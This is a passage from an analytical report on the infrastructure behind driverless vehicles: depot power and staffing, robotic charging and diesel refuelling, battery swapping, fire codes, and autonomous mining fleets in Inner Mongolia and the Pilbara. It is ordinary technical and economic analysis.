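Ming Maa, who runs Moove, the company that manages Waymo's cars in Phoenix, says that a mid-sized market needs four to six depots. Having more depots shortens passengers' waits and reduces "dead miles", the distance cars drive empty. On Hauser's figures, four to six depots in one city would together need 16 to 72 MW.

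The difficulty is when and where cars charge, not the total amount of energy. If Voltera's 40 MW ran at full power all day, it would deliver 960 MWh, enough for nearly 12,000 busy robotaxis at 81 kWh each, or about three times Waymo's fleet in October. But cars tend to charge at the same times, when few people want rides, and a spare charger in one city can't serve a car in another. Operators therefore have to pay for connections much larger than their average demand.

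Neighbours further limit where depots can go. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors unanimously refused Waymo permission to turn the warehouse beside its Toland Street depot into offices and staff parking. Residents near other Californian depots have complained of noise and light, and the city of Santa Monica sued Waymo to stop a depot from operating past its curfew. On Mission Street in San Francisco, Waymo rents the lower half of a car park whose upper half belongs to the residents of an apartment building. The worker in Guillaud's account says the space is so tight that jams are frequent.

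Old industrial sites avoid some of these problems because they already have large power supplies. Revel, a charging company, converted part of a former Pfizer complex in Brooklyn into a charging hub for drivers of electric ride-hail cars. The hub has 7 MW for 25 stalls, or 280 kW each. Robotaxi hubs could use the same model.

Uber plans to spend $100 million on depots in three cities, and Lyft has started building an 80,000-square-foot depot in Nashville for Waymo's cars. Terawatt Infrastructure planned to raise up to $1.5 billion for dozens of charging hubs, which suggests tens of millions of dollars per hub. John Casesa, a former Ford executive now at the investment bank Guggenheim, told Axios that no investor would commit $1 billion without knowing that the business works.

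Despite this spending, the depots still depend on the grid. Even a roof as large as the whole Nashville depot would hold only about 1 MW of solar panels. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, described charging companies "pulling those wires from the utility company" when she defended Waymo's record on jobs (Burleigh, 2026, *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren't eliminating human jobs*). Expanding the fleet creates work for electricians and line crews before the cars arrive.

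### How many people per car

Public figures allow only a rough estimate of depot staff per car. Jalopnik reports about 70 workers per depot but does not specify whether that is the full staff or one shift. The number of depots in the Bay Area is also uncertain. The estimate below assumes that the area's roughly 1,000 cars use four to six depots, Maa's figure for a mid-sized market.

| | Four depots | Six depots |
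|---|---|---|
| **70 workers in total at each depot** | 280 workers, or one for every 3.6 cars | 420 workers, or one for every 2.4 cars |
| **70 workers on each of three shifts** | 840 workers, or one for every 1.2 cars | 1,260 workers, or one for every 0.8 cars |

The larger numbers may be nearer the truth for Toland Street. Business Insider counted at least 40 people in the break room there on one afternoon, more than half the staff if the total were 70. Part-time work and days off would raise the headcount further. Even so, removing the driver has probably saved labour. A taxi on the road for 12 hours every day needs two full-time drivers, in addition to the cleaning, energy and repairs that a robotaxi also needs.

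Waymo stated in 2026 that it had 70 remote assistants, or about one for every 43 cars in its fleet of 3,000. Even by the lowest estimate in the table, depot workers in the Bay Area alone outnumber them four to one.

Burleigh cites a much lower estimate from a 2024 study by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that companies need about 190 workers to build and service every 1,000 driverless vehicles. The study projects 114,000 jobs from 9 million vehicles deployed over 15 years, or 600,000 vehicles a year, so the ratio applies to one year's production. Dividing the same jobs among all 9 million vehicles gives fewer than 13 workers per 1,000. Waymo's depots appear to employ more than 20 times that ratio, without building any cars. The study covers production, distribution, maintenance, upgrades and repairs, so it may leave out cleaning and charging. It may also assume much more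 automated depots than today's.

### Who holds the nozzle

Diesel trucks refuel less often than robotaxis recharge. Aurora's trucks can travel about 1,000 miles on one tank, according to Aurora (2025), and at launch the company chose only routes within that range. Its pre-trip inspections include checking that the truck has enough fuel for the run, and the truck's system monitors the fuel level on the way.

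Aurora has installed pumps at some of its terminals so that trucks can refuel there. It doesn't need them at every terminal, since a truck running between Dallas and Houston can always refuel at the same end. For routes longer than 1,000 miles, Aurora plans to add fueling points along the way.

Terminal staff probably fuel Aurora's trucks. Aurora lists terminal operators and fleet support technicians among the jobs it has created, but it does not say whether either group does the fueling. Someone has to handle an ordinary diesel nozzle, and Aurora mentions no machine that does so. On the Paccar trucks that still carried an observer in July 2026, the observer could have done the fueling.

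Kodiak, by contrast, used another company's pumps. In August 2023 it opened a "truckport" at a Pilot travel center in Villa Rica, Georgia, west of Atlanta. Human drivers brought trailers there for the highway run and collected them afterwards. Kodiak Robotics and Pilot Company (2023) listed refueling among the services at the travel center, along with light maintenance and inspections designed for self-driving trucks, but did not say who would refuel the trucks. Kodiak did not begin regular service with empty cabs until late 2024, so in 2023 the person on board could have done it.

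The truckport needed little new infrastructure because Pilot already had the diesel lanes and a way to keep them supplied. Pilot had more than 1,500 tanker trucks, the third-largest tanker fleet in North America, and supplied about 14 billion gallons of fuel a year. At 8,000 gallons a load, that is about 1.75 million deliveries a year. A driverless truck that refuels at a Pilot stop therefore depends on many human truck drivers, regardless of who operates the pump.

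### Sand trucks in the Permian Basin

Atlas Energy Solutions' trucks are the best example of driverless trucks in daily use, because nobody rides in the cabs. They collect sand from the end of a 42-mile conveyor belt and carry it to the wells over private oil-field roads, often at less than 20 mph. In mid-2025 they ran nearly around the clock, stopping only for scheduled maintenance or refueling, according to the trade outlet Tank Transport.

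The trucks burn diesel, but the published accounts don't identify who fuels them. The fuel might come from a tank in the yard or a visiting tanker, but both normally need a person to handle the hose. Atlas works with Kodiak on maintenance and remote monitoring at its 18,000-square-foot support building in Odessa, Texas. Technicians can replace failed sensors in minutes by swapping the whole pod on the truck's mirror.

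By early 2026 the fleet had grown to 28 trucks, which logged more than 23,500 driverless hours in the first quarter, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Atlas Expands Kodiak Driverless Truck Fleet in Permian Basin*. If all 28 were available for the full 90 days, each averaged a little over nine hours a day. The average would be higher if some joined partway through. It still seems well short of round-the-clock running, and less than half the 20 hours a day assumed earlier for the 50-truck fleet. Trucks use little fuel while waiting for a well crew, a loading slot or a mechanic, so real demand per truck may be lower than such calculations suggest.

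Published load counts conflict. Heavy Duty Trucking reports about 7,000 deliveries and more than 450,000 tons of sand between the start of driverless operations in 2024 and March 31, 2026. EnergyTech's *Logistics Industry Lauds Atlas Energy for 28-Truck AI-Enabled Driverless Fleet* gives the same tonnage but more than 15,000 loads, and dates both to the first quarter of 2026.

The quarterly reading is hard to believe because it would mean an average of 167 loads a day for three months, nearly as many as the 176 that Atlas announced on July 20 as its daily record. More likely, both counts cover the whole period, but one counts trailers and the other counts trips. The tonnage works out at 64 tons per delivery but only 30 tons per load, and the trucks often pull more than one trailer. A truck with three trailers weighs more than 135 tons when full, which allows for about 30 tons of sand in each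 trailer.

The hours fit this explanation less well. In the first six months of the service, a load took about two hours. The fleet logged roughly 34,000 hours in the two quarters to March 2026, so 7,000 trips would average nearly five hours each, or more if earlier hours are included. Longer routes and queues at the loading point could account for the difference. The safer figure to use is 7,000 trips, and 15,000 is probably a count of trailer loads.

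Driverless trucks now haul sand for oil wells in the Permian Basin, near the start of the diesel supply chain. A long well there takes about 10,000 tons of sand, so 450,000 tons would supply about 45 wells. Operators drill several thousand wells a year in the basin, and human drivers still haul most of the sand. Atlas plans to have 100 driverless trucks by mid-2027. It has already opened a second loading point 90 minutes from the first, and the trucks may begin using public roads early next year.

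EnergyTech links the trucks to a saving of 7 million gallons of diesel over 18 months, but most of that must come from the conveyor, which replaces long truck journeys from the mine. Spread over 7,000 deliveries, the saving would be 1,000 gallons a trip, far more than a truck could burn on such short routes. The trucks' role in fuel supply is also limited, because delivering sand is only one step in completing a well. Crews still drill the well, pump the sand underground and connect the well to a pipeline.

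### A truck with no cab

Most driverless trucks still have a seat and a steering wheel, so a worker can climb in and move one to a pump or charger, but Einride's electric truck has neither. Salisbury (2026) reports in *Lidl and Einride put Germany's first cab-less electric truck on public roads* that the Swedish company and the supermarket chain Lidl put one into daily service in September 2026 at Edermünde, near Kassel in Germany. It carries goods on public roads from a Lidl distribution centre to a nearby store. The companies say its permit from the federal motor transport authority is the first of its kind in the country.

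The short route makes charging simple to organise. The truck returns to the same distribution centre after each trip, where warehouse staff already work, and a charger there could serve it between trips. Nobody can drive the truck from inside, so it has to reach the charger under its own control or a remote operator's. A warehouse worker, a technician or a machine could then connect the cable, and it is unclear which does this at Edermünde.

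## Trials of machines that plug in, swap batteries or pump fuel

Machines can already connect a vehicle to its energy supply without anyone touching the cable or nozzle. A robot in Western Australia has pumped diesel into driverless mine trucks since about 2019, and another plugs in cars at a public charging station in Beijing. Robotaxi depots are further behind, though at least one purpose-built system is being piloted. A site with no staff needs these machines to fail very rarely, and there is little independent evidence of how often they fail.

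### How a robot plugs in a car

The robot roughly estimates the port's location from where the car has parked, then uses a camera to find the port's exact position and angle. Either the robot or the vehicle can open the flap, the vehicle doing so when signalled. Rocsys, a Dutch maker of charging robots, fits heavy vehicles with a powered cover that communicates with the robot by short-range radio, according to SustainabilityHQ's *Rocsys launches S2, its next-generation hands-free charging system for heavy-duty electric fleets*.

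Next, the arm lines up the plug and pushes it in. *Design of a robot for the automatic charging of an electric car* (2022) specifies an accuracy of about 0.5 mm and a push of about 70 newtons, roughly the weight of a 7 kg object, over a depth of 40 mm. A plug that goes in one degree off is 0.7 mm out of line at that depth. It can wedge against the side of the socket, and pushing harder may break something.

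Factory robots often correct a positioning error by pressing a part lightly against a surface and moving it in a spiral until it drops into the hole. This works only if the error is small and the part isn't tilted, according to *Electric Vehicle Automatic Charging System Based on Vision-force Fusion* (2021). The robot in that paper combines a camera with a force sensor in its wrist. A sideways force shows which edge the plug has caught on, so the arm can move away from it.

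A plug can also look connected when it isn't. In *3D Vision Guided Robotic Charging Station for Electric and Plug-in Hybrid Vehicles* (2017), a laboratory robot connected a standard European plug in 8 of 10 attempts, but in 5 of those 8 the plug wasn't all the way in. The other two attempts failed because the robot misjudged how far to rotate the plug. The robot unplugged by retracing its path, which works only if the port hasn't moved. At a depot, a cleaner climbing into the car might shift it on its suspension and move the port.

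The robot has to confirm the connection. The car and charger exchange signals through small pins in the plug, and the car locks the plug in place before the charger sends full power. If any of this fails, the robot can pull back, take new images and try again. A second attempt often corrects a slight misalignment, but it won't help if a pin is bent, a flap is frozen or the car is parked out of reach.

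### Charging robots in use, in pilots and on order

Rocsys's newest system, the M1, hangs from an overhead rail and moves one long arm between as many as ten parking bays. Rocsys (2026) announced in April that the M1 was in a pilot and that large-scale rollout would begin in 2027. Rocsys's partner in the pilot is a robotaxi company it has not named, according to Axios' *Robotaxi depots are all the rage* (2026). The M1 works with different cars and chargers without modifications to either and leaves the floor clear for people to clean and inspect the cars.

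The company claims that at a depot with 50 bays the M1 can make existing staff up to 75 percent more productive and save up to $1.7 million a year. A 75 percent gain would let a depot do the same work with about 43 percent fewer staff. At $29 an hour, the wage of Waymo's depot workers, $1.7 million pays for about 160 hours of work a day. But if each bay charges ten cars a day and each car takes three minutes to plug in and unplug, staff spend only 25 hours a day on that work. Most of the saving would then have to come from something else, perhaps from getting cars back on the road sooner.

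Ports have used Rocsys's earlier robots. APM Terminals (2025) agreed to use them to charge 30 driverless terminal trucks in Rotterdam. Two months later, a Rocsys robot charged a self-driving DAF truck there at an event that TNO's *Demonstrations of automated driving and charging for logistics at Maasvlakte* (2025) describes. At the Port of Long Beach in California, a Rocsys robot charges a container handler that still has a human driver, Air Freight News reported.

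The Beijing station, built by the robotics company Wanxun, is open to the public. 林 (2026), in *机器人能给车自动充电了*, watched a car with no driver park itself there. A flexible arm took the plug from its holder, opened the car's charging flap, inserted the plug and started the charge with no human help. The station reportedly fits more than 130 car models. That is useful where many kinds of car arrive, but a robotaxi operator with two or three models cares more about how often the arm succeeds, and no success rate is given with that figure.

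RoboDock, a three-person San Francisco startup, offers a robot that can be added to an existing depot. YesPress' *RoboDock and the Last Manual Job in a Driverless World* (2026) reports that the robot plugs in the car, checks that power is flowing and then inspects the car with ordinary and thermal cameras. The company says plugging and unplugging by hand costs each depot $900,000 a year. At $29 an hour and three minutes a car, that would pay for about 1,700 cars a day, far more than most depots are likely to charge. The advertised price, which starts at $99 a month, looks too low to cover a robot arm.

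Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car maker, has shown a 152 mm wide charging arm for home garages. Popa (2026) reported in June, in *Xiaomi built a robotic arm that plugs in your EV at home*, that Xiaomi planned to start selling it in China in the last quarter of the year and had not set a price. A home arm's task is easier than a depot arm's because it serves the same car in the same place once or twice a day.

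Tesla showed a robotic charging arm about a decade ago but never delivered it. The company hopes its humanoid robot, Optimus, will plug in its robotaxis until wireless charging is ready. Optimus entered early production only recently. Tesla plans to deliver the first units to business customers in 2027, according to 凤凰网. A humanoid could use existing chargers and might also do other depot work, but it has to solve the same alignment problem as a fixed arm while keeping its balance and handling a heavy cable.

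### A year of robotic charging at the Port of Los Angeles

*The Port of Los Angeles Everport Advanced Cargo Handling Demonstration Project* (Pisano, Hunter and Dunlap, 2026) is the most detailed independent record, though it covers just three electric yard tractors, the short trucks that move containers around a port. People drove the tractors, but a machine made by the Swiss-based company Cavotec plugged them in.

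The manufacturer had to modify each tractor to carry a funnel that guided the charging arm into place. The arm could connect in under ten seconds if the tractor stopped 20 to 75 cm away, within 25 cm of the right position sideways and within 5 cm of the right height.

Between May 17, 2022 and the end of May 2023, the machines delivered 249 charges, or about two every three days. A robotaxi depot that makes 500 connections a day would match that total in 12 hours. The average charge delivered 21 kWh, about a tenth of a tractor's battery.

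In late April 2022, port staff found that the brackets holding the funnel had broken on one tractor and cracked on another. Both were out of service until August while the manufacturer, BYD, waited for materials from China and made stronger brackets. On October 30, a pin in one tractor's charging connection stopped engaging. The replacement needed special materials, and the tractor couldn't charge until a technician repaired it on January 13, 75 days later.

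The workers who looked after the chargers said they sometimes had to engage the arm several times before a charge would start. Pisano and colleagues still concluded that the system performed consistently well once it was certified and running. The published figures count charges but not attempts, so the arm's failure rate can't be calculated from them. The tractors also ran for only 1,466 hours instead of the expected 4,500, partly because drivers preferred the diesel and gas models.

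Rocsys claims a success rate of more than 99.9 percent for the M1, based on its own data. The Los Angeles trial was far too small to test that figure. Even if one connection in 100 failed, ten times the maximum failure rate Rocsys claims, there would be about an 8 percent chance (0.99²⁴⁹) of seeing no failures in 249 connections. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one connection in 1,000 fails, an operator needs about 3,000 successes in a row. A depot with 500 connections a day could make that many in six days, so a robotaxi company could check the claim quickly if it published its results.

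### What a 1 percent failure rate means with nobody on site

At 500 connections a day, a 1 percent failure rate means five failures a day on average. A technician who needs ten minutes for each would spend less than an hour on them, compared with 25 hours to plug in every car by hand. The robot would remove almost all the labor of plugging in, but somebody would still have to come to the depot nearly every day.

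Failures accumulate when nobody is there to repair them. Suppose a depot has 50 bays, each bay makes ten connections a day, and a failed connection puts its bay out of use until someone repairs it. If each connection fails with probability *p*, the expected share of bays still working after *d* days without repairs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰ᵈ.

| Failure rate | Failures on the first day | Bays working after 7 days | Bays working after 30 days |
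|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 25 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 47 | 37 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 50 | 49 |

At 1 percent, the depot loses half its bays in a week and nearly all of them in a month. At the rate Rocsys claims, it still has about three-quarters of them after a month, but only about eight bays after six months.

The assumption that every failure closes a bay is pessimistic, because often the car can back out and try another bay, or the robot can succeed on its second attempt. If only one failure in ten closes a bay, a 1 percent failure rate gives the results in the 0.1 percent row. Shared equipment can make a failure worse than assumed, because one jammed M1 arm could stop ten bays at once. A car with a broken port fails at every bay it tries and eventually runs out of charge.

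A depot could prepare for this with spare bays and arms. It could also have a second robot that clears jams and replaces damaged plugs, though that robot would need maintenance too.

### Charging without a plug

Inductive charging removes the plug, the flap and the arm. A coil in the ground carries a current that reverses tens of thousands of times a second and creates a changing magnetic field. The field produces a voltage in a second coil under the car, and electronics turn the resulting current into direct current for the battery. The size of the voltage is:

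V = 2πf × M × I

Here *f* is the frequency, *I* is the current in the ground coil, and *M*, the mutual inductance, measures how strongly the two coils are linked. *M* falls as the gap between the coils widens or the car parks off centre. The electronics can compensate for a few centimetres of error, so this kind of charging suits a driverless car that parks accurately.

Wireless charging is slow. Popa reported in the article on Tesla's robotaxi stations that Tesla has demonstrated it at up to 25 kW for the Cybercab, which has a 48 kWh battery. A full charge at that rate takes almost two hours, and matching the output of ten 100 kW chargers would take 40 such pads. Tesla plans a hub in Austin with 80 wireless units, which could deliver a total of 2 MW at 25 kW each. American regulators have approved the Cybercab's wireless system, but 凤凰网 says it is unlikely to be in service in 2027.

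Every bay needs its own coil and power electronics, and every car needs a receiver. Metal objects left on the pad, such as cans or tools, can heat up in the magnetic field, so the pad has to detect them and switch off. Someone or something then has to remove them. Repairing a buried coil may mean digging up the floor. But a pad has few moving parts to wear out, and a broken one closes only its own bay.

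Coils buried in a row under a traffic lane can also charge vehicles as they drive. Each coil switches on as a vehicle passes over it. A truck that uses 2 kWh per mile at 50 mph needs an average of 100 kW. If the road supplied 200 kW, about half of a long route would need coils for the truck to arrive with as much charge as it had at the start. On the 219 miles between Dallas and Houston, that is about 110 miles of coils in each direction. The trucks could carry smaller batteries and stop less often, but the operator would have to maintain electrical equipment along a busy highway instead of in one yard.

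### Swapping the battery

For a battery swap, the vehicle parks over or beside a machine, and sensors measure exactly where it has stopped. The machine supports the pack, releases the locks, separates the electrical connectors and any coolant pipes, and carries the pack to a charging rack. It then fits a charged pack, closes the locks and checks the connections before the vehicle drives off. The swap typically takes a few minutes, and the empty pack can then charge slowly.

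Driverless haul trucks at the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia use battery-swap stations. Battery swapping works best where one operator controls the vehicles, because every pack has to fit every vehicle and every rack.

Swapping a battery involves more heavy machinery than plugging in a cable. One of CATL's 171 kWh blocks probably weighs about a tonne, and the locks have to hold it in place on rough roads. At a failure rate of 1 percent, about two of the nearly 200 daily swaps in the 50-truck example would fail. A truck with its battery partly or fully removed may be unable to drive away, so one jam can block the station for every truck behind it.

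### Robots that pump diesel

Robotic refueling came into daily use with driverless vehicles before robotic charging did at robotaxi depots. International Mining reported in 2020 that Robofuel, made by the New Zealand company Scott Automation, had passed its acceptance tests with driverless trucks at an iron ore mine in Western Australia's Pilbara region in late 2019 and gone into production use. Several mines later used it, one of them with driverless Komatsu trucks, according to International Mining's *Autonomous refuelling solution for mining trucks from Universal Field Robots*.

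Cameras and other sensors find the truck's fuel tank and measure its angle, and a robotic arm connects the nozzle to it. If the truck moves during the fill, the arm retracts, according to Scott Automation's *See the Robofuel Autonomous refuelling system in action*. A driver or a remote operations center can supervise. Mines save travel time as well as labor, since a truck can spend up to an hour a day driving to a staffed fuel station. The robot and its tank can sit beside the haul road or in the pit, though someone still has to fill the tank.

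An Australian competitor, Universal Field Robots, has tested its AutoFuel system near the Port of Brisbane. The company expects a fill to take about five minutes, compared with up to 30 by hand. Most of the difference probably comes from faster pumping and less waiting, since a person needs only about a minute to attach a nozzle.

Filling stations have begun to use robots too, but mainly for drivers' convenience. At a station in Abu Dhabi, the driver chooses the fuel on a touchscreen or in an app, a robotic arm fills the tank, and the driver receives a message when fuelling is finished, according to The National's *Adnoc Distribution's AI-powered robotic pump attendant turns heads* (2024). A driverless truck could presumably order fuel by data link.

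The military has worked on the problem for longer but has made less progress. In 2010 a robot twice connected a fuel nozzle to a mock-up of a fighter jet, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL successfully tests robot refueler* (2010). In 2020 an Army robot pumped fuel into a K-MAX helicopter several times while its rotors were turning. The U.S. Army's *AR3P Program Background (2017-2019) and Robotic Hot Refueling Demonstrations (Sep-Oct 2020)* (2023) reports no anomalies in those tests. But contractors operated the system, its tank held only 90 gallons, and a soldier attached a wire to carry away static electricity, even though the robot had its own grounding system. The Army had no formal requirement for the robot and was giving up the program.

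The Army also hired the Colorado company Stratom in 2021 to build a refueling robot for driverless supply trucks. The company's president, Mark Gordon, explains in *Stratom Develops Robotic Refueling System for U.S. Army Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (Demaitre, 2021) that an operator would start the process and the robot would do the rest. He expected vibration, dust, rain and snow to be among the main difficulties. The robot would travel to the vehicles on a truck with its own fuel tank and generator. This design could also suit ports such as Everport's terminal in Los Angeles, where a fuel truck drives around to fill the parked diesel machines.

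### Vapor, spills and fire rules

A failed plug usually just leaves a car uncharged, because the charger doesn't send full power until it has confirmed the connection. A failed fuel nozzle can spill diesel onto the ground or a hot engine. Diesel is safer than petrol if spilled, since it normally has to reach about 52 °C before it gives off enough vapor to ignite, while petrol gives off enough at temperatures far below freezing.

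Robots at ordinary filling stations have to work around petrol vapor, which a spark in a motor or switch could ignite. The patent for a *Robotic system for automatic refuelling of vehicles* keeps the arm's electronics in a housing filled with gas at slightly above atmospheric pressure, so that vapor can't leak in. The Danish company Autofuel, unrelated to the Australian robot of the same name, has certified its robot for explosive atmospheres at up to 60 °C, according to MobilityPlaza's *Autofuel develops groundbreaking tech for warm conditions, now ATEX certified for 60°C* (2025).

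American fire codes used to require an employee on the premises of public filling stations. They now generally allow unattended stations if local authorities approve, according to PEI, the trade association for fuel equipment companies. In Houston, at one end of Aurora's first driverless route, the Houston Permitting Center says an unattended station needs a permit and a committee's approval. "Unattended" in these rules means the station has no employee, but the customer normally still stands at the pump.

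The Illinois Office of the State Fire Marshal's *Unattended Self-Service Motor Fuel Dispensing Facilities and Islands* requires stations to have automatic fire detection or suppression that shuts off the pumps and alerts the fire service. Signs instruct customers to press an emergency stop if there is a fire or spill. A robot would need its own way to detect spills, because the required fire detectors wouldn't detect fuel that hadn't ignited.

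After 250 gallons of diesel, someone also has to reset the latch that holds the nozzle open. Filling one truck with two nearly empty 150-gallon tanks would exceed that limit. A robot might be able to reset the latch, but the emergency stop is a bigger obstacle. After it has been triggered, the owner or an attendant has to restart the pumps by hand once the cause has been fixed. A false alarm could therefore shut a fully driverless fuel site until a person arrived.

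### Diesel robots compared with charging robots

| | Charging | Diesel refueling |
|---|---|---|
| **In regular use** | Wanxun's public station in Beijing | Robofuel at Australian mines |
| **Pilot or trial** | Rocsys M1 for robotaxis, Cavotec in Los Angeles | AutoFuel near Brisbane, the Army's helicopter robot |
| **Planned** | Xiaomi's home arm, Optimus, Tesla's wireless hub | Stratom's Army prototype, as of 2021 |

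Mines suit robots because one company controls the fuel point, the road to it and every truck that uses it. A large haul truck also earns enough to justify an expensive machine. Robotaxi depots share some of these advantages, so Robofuel's record is encouraging for them. However, neither Scott Automation nor its customers have published a failure rate to compare with the one Rocsys claims.

Diesel trucks also need fewer connections. The 50 diesel trucks in the earlier example could each refuel once a day, so a robot that failed 1 percent of the time would fail about once every two days. If the same fleet were electric, it would plug in about 180 times a day and have nearly two failures a day. The gap would be narrower for diesel trucks with a tank on each side, because the robot would have to fill both tanks unless a pipe connected them.

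A terminal that fuels only one company's driverless trucks would be fairly similar to a mine in these respects. A public truck stop would be much harder to automate because it serves many makes of truck with different fuel caps, and human drivers wait in the same lanes.

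## Case studies: driverless mines and ports with their own power

Some mining companies own a power station or a solar farm as well as the trucks, roads and chargers. In principle, such a company could run a driverless fleet without buying energy from anyone. The closest examples are two coal mines in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, and a group of iron ore mines in the Pilbara. None of them yet combines a driverless electric fleet with a power supply that is clearly its own, and people still work at all of them.

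### The trucks at Yimin

China Huaneng Group, a state-owned electricity company, put 100 driverless electric trucks into service at its Yimin coal mine on May 15, 2025. They carry away the earth and rock that cover the coal. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, supplied the driving software and helped build the mine's mobile network. Each truck has no cab and can haul 90 tonnes at up to 50 km/h, according to Huawei's *World's First Fleet of 100 5G-A Autonomous Electric Mining Trucks Launched*.

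The mine began its trials in 2020 with converted diesel trucks. According to Huawei's *North China's Yimin Mine deploys world's first fleet* (2025), they were 87 percent as productive as trucks with human drivers in early tests and 120 percent as productive by 2024. Nine electric trucks then moved 1.3 million cubic metres of earth before the full fleet arrived. Each truck has a 568 kWh battery, which a machine swaps in five or six minutes.

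Huaneng has not published the fleet's electricity use, but the diesel it replaces allows a rough estimate. Wei and Yuan (2025), in *Green unmanned mining trucks help Inner Mongolia slash emissions*, report that the fleet replaces more than 15,000 tonnes of diesel a year, or about 4.7 million gallons. Burning that much diesel releases about 187 GWh of heat (a GWh is 1,000 MWh), of which diesel engines would convert about 75 GWh into motion. If the electric trucks lose 15 percent of their energy between the charger and the wheels, they need about 88 GWh a year. That is 240 MWh a day for the fleet, or 2.4 MWh per truck.

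Huawei's own efficiency figure, 0.2 kWh per kilometre for each cubic metre carried, fits this estimate. A truck carrying a full load of 43 cubic metres uses 8.6 kWh per kilometre, so 2.4 MWh a day would move it about 280 km. Trucks use less energy on the empty return trip, so the actual distance could be longer.

At this rate the fleet uses about 420 full packs a day, and it needs more swaps than that if packs are replaced before they are empty. At six minutes each, 420 swaps take 42 hours, so the fleet needs at least two swap bays, and two would each be busy for 21 hours a day.

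### Is Yimin's electricity really solar?

Wei and Yuan quote the mine's director, Shu Yingqiu, as saying that the trucks' power is "entirely sourced from photovoltaic green energy". Huawei makes the same claim. Neither explains what charges the batteries at night, although the trucks work around the clock.

Solar power could supply the whole fleet. The trucks draw 10 MW on average. With a winter capacity factor of 15 percent, they would need about 67 MW of panels, which is a modest solar farm. Yimin lies at almost 49 degrees north and has about 16 hours of darkness in midwinter, so the site would also have to store 160 MWh for each night. That would fill 32 standard battery containers or about 280 truck packs, nearly three for every truck. Spare packs at the swap stations could provide some of this, but cloudy days would require more storage. Temperatures at the mine can fall below −48 °C,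 and cold batteries need heating before they can charge quickly.

No published account describes a solar farm with that much storage at Yimin. The director's statement more likely refers to yearly totals. The panels may feed as much electricity into the grid over a year as the trucks take out, or Huaneng may buy solar power through the grid. Either way, at night the trucks would run on electricity from whatever power plants were operating. One of the project's partners, State Grid Smart Internet of Vehicles, belongs to China's largest grid company, which makes a grid connection likely but doesn't prove it.

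The mine supplies coal to a power station 5 km away that belongs to the same company, according to Global Energy Monitor's *华能伊敏煤电有限责任公司露天矿*. Global Energy Monitor's *Yimin power station* lists the plant's capacity as at least 3,400 MW, though some units are not operating. The trucks' average draw would be about 0.3 percent of that capacity.

If this plant charges the trucks, they help to produce their own energy. They clear the earth and rock so that other machines can dig out the coal, which the plant burns to generate electricity. The swap stations would then use that electricity to charge the trucks' battery packs. No published source confirms that the plant charges the trucks, but a grid connection at Yimin would probably deliver a good deal of the plant's power.

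The loop would need very little of the mine's coal. Yimin's coal is lignite, which has a low energy content, and a kilogram yields perhaps 1.3 kWh of electricity. The fleet's 240 MWh a day would therefore take about 185 tonnes, roughly two truckloads, out of the approximately 96,000 tonnes the mine can produce daily.

If the electric trucks run mainly on lignite power, they may emit more carbon dioxide than the diesel trucks they replaced. Lignite plants emit about a tonne of carbon dioxide per MWh, so charging the fleet from one would emit around 88,000 tonnes a year. Wei and Yuan give the saving from replacing diesel as 48,000 tonnes.

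### Who still works at Yimin

Yimin used to need about 300 trucks and 1,200 drivers to run day and night, according to Electrek's *This mine put 100 autonomous electric haul trucks to work*. That is four drivers per truck, so the 100 driverless trucks do the work of at least 400 people, or 480 if each truck is 20 percent more productive.

Global Energy Monitor nonetheless lists 2,320 employees at the mine. Most of them probably have little to do with charging trucks, but if the power came from the mine's own coal, the energy supply would depend on many of them. The power station has a separate staff.

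Some people also work directly on the driverless system. The trucks record the condition of the haul roads and alert maintenance crews when a road needs repair. Technicians adjust the trucks, and staff can control them remotely over a mobile network, whose masts, cables and computers someone has to maintain. If a road-repair crew stopped coming, the trucks might get stuck well before the power ran out.

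Electrek quotes Tang Wensheng, a senior adviser at Yimin, as putting the automatic swap stations' success rate above 98 percent. If the rate were exactly 98 percent, about eight of the 420 daily swaps would fail. A bay in continuous use would fail once every 50 swaps, or about every five hours. Many failures may clear on a second attempt, but some must need a technician. Tang's figure is valuable because operators of robotic chargers and fuel pumps rarely publish success rates from daily service. It is well below the 99.9 percent that Rocsys claims for plugging in robotaxis, though changing a heavy battery is harder.

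### Thirty trucks at Xilinhot

A second coal mine in Inner Mongolia, near the city of Xilinhot, had 30 driverless battery trucks and two swap stations in February 2025. The mine belongs to Datang, another state-owned electricity company, and there were plans to add 20 trucks and two more stations, according to International Mining's *Qiyuan Green Power on Xilinhot auto & battery swap mining truck fleet* (2025). Qiyuan, which supplied the batteries and stations, is affiliated with a third state power company.

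Two robots at each station swap a battery in under five minutes. The trucks use the CTB800 pack, whose name suggests a capacity of about 800 kWh. Trucks with larger packs need fewer swaps, so there are fewer chances for a swap to fail.

Qiyuan says a station can finish a swap already under way if the power fails. This keeps a truck from being stranded without a battery, but it doesn't let the station start another swap or charge the packs in its racks. If the trucks use energy at about the Yimin rate and cover the 280 km a day that Qiyuan assumes, a full 800 kWh pack lasts around eight hours. The trucks' packs would hold different amounts of charge when the power failed, so the average truck could continue for about four hours. International Mining does not identify the source of the stations' electricity.

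One of Qiyuan's figures is almost certainly wrong. The company estimates that the 30 trucks save 550 tonnes of diesel and 18 million yuan in energy costs a year. That works out to 18 tonnes of diesel per truck, compared with 150 at Yimin, and a saving of more than 32,000 yuan per tonne, several times the price of diesel. A figure of 5,500 tonnes would fit both the Yimin figure and the cost saving, so the published number may be missing a zero.

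### Fortescue's private grid in the Pilbara

Fortescue is building its own, much larger power supply for its Australian mines. It is a microgrid, a set of generators, batteries and controls that can run separately from the main grid. The company plans 1.2 GW of solar, 600 MW of wind and 4 to 5 GWh of battery storage by 2028, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Fortescue fast-tracks ‘world's largest off-grid system’ with 4-5GWh battery storage in Australia*. Fortescue (2026) has since listed four solar farms that together exceed 1.4 GW.

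Its first battery haul truck started work at the Eliwana mine on December 3, 2026, according to The Queenslander's *Electric for the long haul* (2026). The truck carries 240 tonnes and should save 580,000 litres of diesel a year. The table shows the progress of the rest of the project, using figures from The Queenslander, Fortescue and Energy-Storage.news.

| | State of the work in 2026 | Target |
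|---|---|---|
| **Solar** | Construction of the last of four farms began in May | More than 1.4 GW in 2028 |
| **Wind** | 133 MW under construction | 600 MW by 2028 |
| **Storage** | Two battery sites commissioned, a 650 MWh site under construction | 4 to 5 GWh by 2028 |
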